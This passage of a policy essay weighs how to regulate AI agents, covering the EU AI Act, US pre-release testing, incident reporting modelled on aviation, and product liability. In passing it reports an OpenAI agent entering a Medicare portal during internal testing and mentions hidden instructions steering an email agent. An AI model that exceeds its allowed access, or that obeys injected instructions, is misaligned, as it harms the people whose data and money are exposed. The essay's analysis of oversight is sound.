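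Those duties are the most obvious gap in sector rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document how a model works and share that information with companies that build on it. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, secure it, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A sector regulator that finds a faulty agent can usually pursue only the clinic or bank that used it, whereas the AI Office can pursue the company that built the model.

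The Act might still miss a widespread but minor fault, because a "serious incident" means something like a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. An update that makes a model misread dates 2,000 times a week might never cause an event serious enough to report, even though thousands of people would lose time and money.

Most of the Act's other duties depend on what an AI system is for, and the Act does not define "agent". The same software is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but lightly regulated when it summarises meeting notes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists what each of nine common types of agent does and which laws that triggers. It places personal assistants, which answer email and book travel, among the lightly regulated types.

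If the Sacramento agent were used in Europe, it would probably have to say that it was an AI and comply with data protection law, but it would escape the high-risk duties unless its maker intended a medical use. The FDA's rules also depend on intended use and have the same weakness. The Act adds a duty for makers of high-risk systems to consider misuse that they could reasonably foresee. Nannini and colleagues advise companies with all-purpose agents either to block uses such as hiring and health care, in both the contract and the software, or to design for the strictest rules that might apply.

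They also advise listing everything an agent can do, every system it connects to and everyone it might affect, before arguing about its legal category. Limits on its powers should be enforced outside the model. An agent that only needs to read email, for example, should have no means of sending or deleting it, so that a hidden instruction cannot make it do either. This is good advice under any law. For the woman's bank account, it would mean a spending limit that the agent could not raise.

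Nannini and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes after launch in ways its maker cannot trace. The Act treats a large enough change as a new product that needs a new assessment, and a company that can't trace the changes can't tell when it needs one. The argument is convincing as a reading of the text, but no authority can test it until the high-risk duties apply. When they wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

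### Overlap in Europe

Nannini and colleagues count eight other sets of EU rules that may apply to an agent alongside the Act. The EU has conceded that overlap is a problem and is moving parts of the Act, which covers all sectors, back into sector law. The July 2026 law took machinery out of the Act's direct reach, so machine makers will follow AI requirements written into their own sector's law. Cars and aircraft were already treated this way. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify where existing product law protects people as well as the Act does, so that companies need not comply twice.

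Enforcement is also divided among authorities. The AI Office alone supervises an AI system built by the developer of the underlying model, or by a company in the same group. Exceptions include medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, and some systems provided by financial institutions. If OpenAI sold a personal agent based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise a startup's agent based on the same model. If an agent could move between a hospital and a bank, each authority might still see only part of what it did.

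But the European authorities have obligations to one another that the British forum's members lack. The AI Office must promptly pass on the serious incident reports it receives about the high-risk systems it supervises. When a national authority asks it to investigate a company whose systems it supervises, it must say within four months whether it will. That is slow for a fault that spreads in a day, but better than having no right to an answer.

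The Act would have done little about the Medicare breach. It generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was running the agent internally. Even if the underlying model had already been on sale in Europe, the Act would have required OpenAI to tell the AI Office in Brussels, but not to warn a government agency in Australia.

Of the earlier cases, such a law best fits phone use while driving. NHTSA could not show that a phone was vehicle equipment, so it had no clear way to require a driving mode. A law with duties for the makers of general-purpose products would have applied whether or not a phone was vehicle equipment. Somebody would still have had to write the technical standard, which Europe's experience suggests could have taken years.

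### American access before release

The United States has concentrated on the most capable models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

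The government is right that the order doesn't create a licence, which is a permission that the law requires before a company may sell something. In practice, though, every developer has now seen the government take a competitor's models off the market for 19 days, and will think hard before refusing a voluntary request. Wu recommended this sort of pressure for new industries. The Commerce Department also had a legal power it could use at once, which the FCC lacked when it threatened internet providers.

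Cortez's objection to leaving threats in place applies more strongly here. A company that applies to the FDA for clearance knows what it must prove, and the agency publishes a summary of the devices it clears. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders cannot tell what the tests are, what counts as failing, or whether the government treats all developers alike. Companies bear much of the burden of licensing without the published criteria and right of appeal that usually come with it. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a record of what the regulator did and why, so secrecy would also make capture very hard to detect.

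Access before release helps catch dangers in the model itself. Thirty days is long enough to check whether a model can break into computer networks, and perhaps to find a fault that would otherwise reach thousands of clinics and banks. No such test would have found the old treatment plan in one woman's file, and testing a model alone reveals little about how thousands of agents will affect one another. The scheme also depends on a release. OpenAI had not released the agent that entered the Medicare portal, and a company can run a model internally for months before offering it to anyone.

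It probably would not have closed a gap in the earlier cases either. The case that comes closest is Instant Blood Pressure, but the FDA already had the power to review that product before sale and apparently did not use it.

### Reporting what went wrong

Aviation offers the best model for learning from failures that several organisations share. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss.

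The American government responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish the people who report. NASA removes names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. The system has collected about two million reports. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

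An equivalent for AI would collect reports from clinics, banks and taxi firms in one place, with the name and version of the model involved. If firms reported only 1% of the 2,000 weekly errors from the date-reading fault, the system would receive about 20 reports a week on the same model. An analyst could spot a pattern that a medical board with one complaint would miss. Firms would have to know which model they were using, though, and a clinic that buys software from a startup often doesn't.

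Confidentiality needs more care in AI incident reporting than in aviation. Pilots can report in confidence partly because the NTSB investigates serious accidents separately and publishes its findings. California kept ride-hailing companies' reports secret without a similar public source, and city planners lost data they needed. An AI incident-reporting system should protect the identities of patients and of employees who report, but there is little reason to hide the model's name.

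A company that fears a scandal also won't report voluntarily, so the most serious events need a binding duty to report. NHTSA's crash order shows that a regulator can impose such a duty under an existing power. But much depends on how a reportable event is defined. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", generally within 15 days. Most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

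A rule like the one that gives American banks 36 hours to report a computer-security incident would have helped more. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, so the company would have had to tell the Australian government by about August 14, nearly four weeks before it sent the email. No deadline would have helped in the eight weeks before the team recorded the breach, when nobody had noticed it in OpenAI's records. The rules would also need to require developers to keep logs of what their agents do and review them promptly.

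Shared reporting would have helped in several of the earlier cases. Pharmacies began refusing Done's prescriptions two years before the arrests, and a common system could have sent their suspicions to the DEA and the medical boards at the same time. Requiring each of Synapse's banks to report unreconciled balances to one place might have exposed the shortfall in 2023.

### Making somebody pay

Reports to regulators do not compensate people who are harmed, but product liability law can. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove, a court may presume it. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this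 may include the developer of the AI model used in a product.

Under those rules, the woman with the broken wrist would have a claim against the startup as well as her doctor. She would still have to persuade a court that an agent is defective if it relies on an outdated plan, and courts have had little chance to decide such questions. The $64 would remain lost, because the directive covers injury and some damage to property and data but not purely financial losses. Nor would the directive help with crowded appointment books or a breach that injured nobody.

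A right to damages is also of little use against a company like Aura, which could not pay. Compulsory insurance for AI agents that can spend money or request medicines, like California's for ride-hailing, would protect customers if a startup went bankrupt. An insurer would also want to see the logs before setting a price. The rule would need to define exactly when cover applies, which California's first rule did not do.

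### The case for leaving AI to the sectors

The best argument for relying on existing regulators is that they know their industries. The FDA could explain in 2025 why a falsely low blood pressure reading at home is dangerous, and the simplest fix for the mistake in Sacramento was a rule about how doctors renew prescriptions. A general AI regulator would have to learn such things or ask the existing regulators. But few medical boards can test a large AI model, and having every board try would be wasteful. A central laboratory could test models for all of them and leave the decisions to the boards.

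Sector rules also fit their setting better. A doctor has time to read why software recommends a drug and benefits from the explanation, but an explanation wouldn't help when a car must brake in half a second. Europe's decision on machinery supports this argument, and so does its trouble with standards, since it has proved hard to write one set of requirements for uses that have so little in common. The argument is weaker for an AI model that underlies both products, because the same fault in it can affect both the doctor and the car.

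Duplicate regulation is a real burden, but relying on sector rules does not avoid it. American payment companies and online doctors already need licences state by state. A new AI law adds least to this burden when it covers only what sector rules cannot, such as duties on model developers and a common place to report.

Capture is the hardest objection to judge. Companies would have only one agency to influence if there were a single AI regulator, and it would deal every day with the same few developers, whose engineers it would need to hire. Its staff might be more lenient if they hoped for an outside job, but the evidence from the SEC is mixed. Lawyers who left the SEC for private firms had been tougher than their colleagues, but when a federal restriction made some lawyers less valuable to outside employers, those lawyers brought more cases. On the other hand, an agency that oversees many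 industries can be harder to capture, because those industries want different things. The seven cases support this slightly. The best evidence of capture came from the Texas Medical Board, which oversees one profession, while the FTC, which covers most of the economy, seemed to fail on health data because of neglect.

A single regulator is also easier for a new government to disable. The CFPB was the main federal agency for consumer finance, and in 2025 a change of leadership and two votes in Congress ended its case against Zelle and its supervision of payment apps. Davies and Smakman find that established systems guard against undue influence by having several independent institutions that can hold one another to account. They also warn that giving regulators the additional goal of promoting innovation or competitiveness can weaken safety without much public benefit. This would affect both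 a single AI regulator and a sector regulator.

Overlap between regulators has sometimes helped the public. The FTC acted against the Instant Blood Pressure app when the FDA apparently did not, and Massachusetts challenged Robinhood's game-like features when no federal rule covered them. Both actions were possible because more than one body had the power to act. Replacing the sector regulators with an AI regulator would remove that overlap. An AI regulator should therefore work alongside them, with its own duties and its own access to developers, so that there is another body able to act when they do not.
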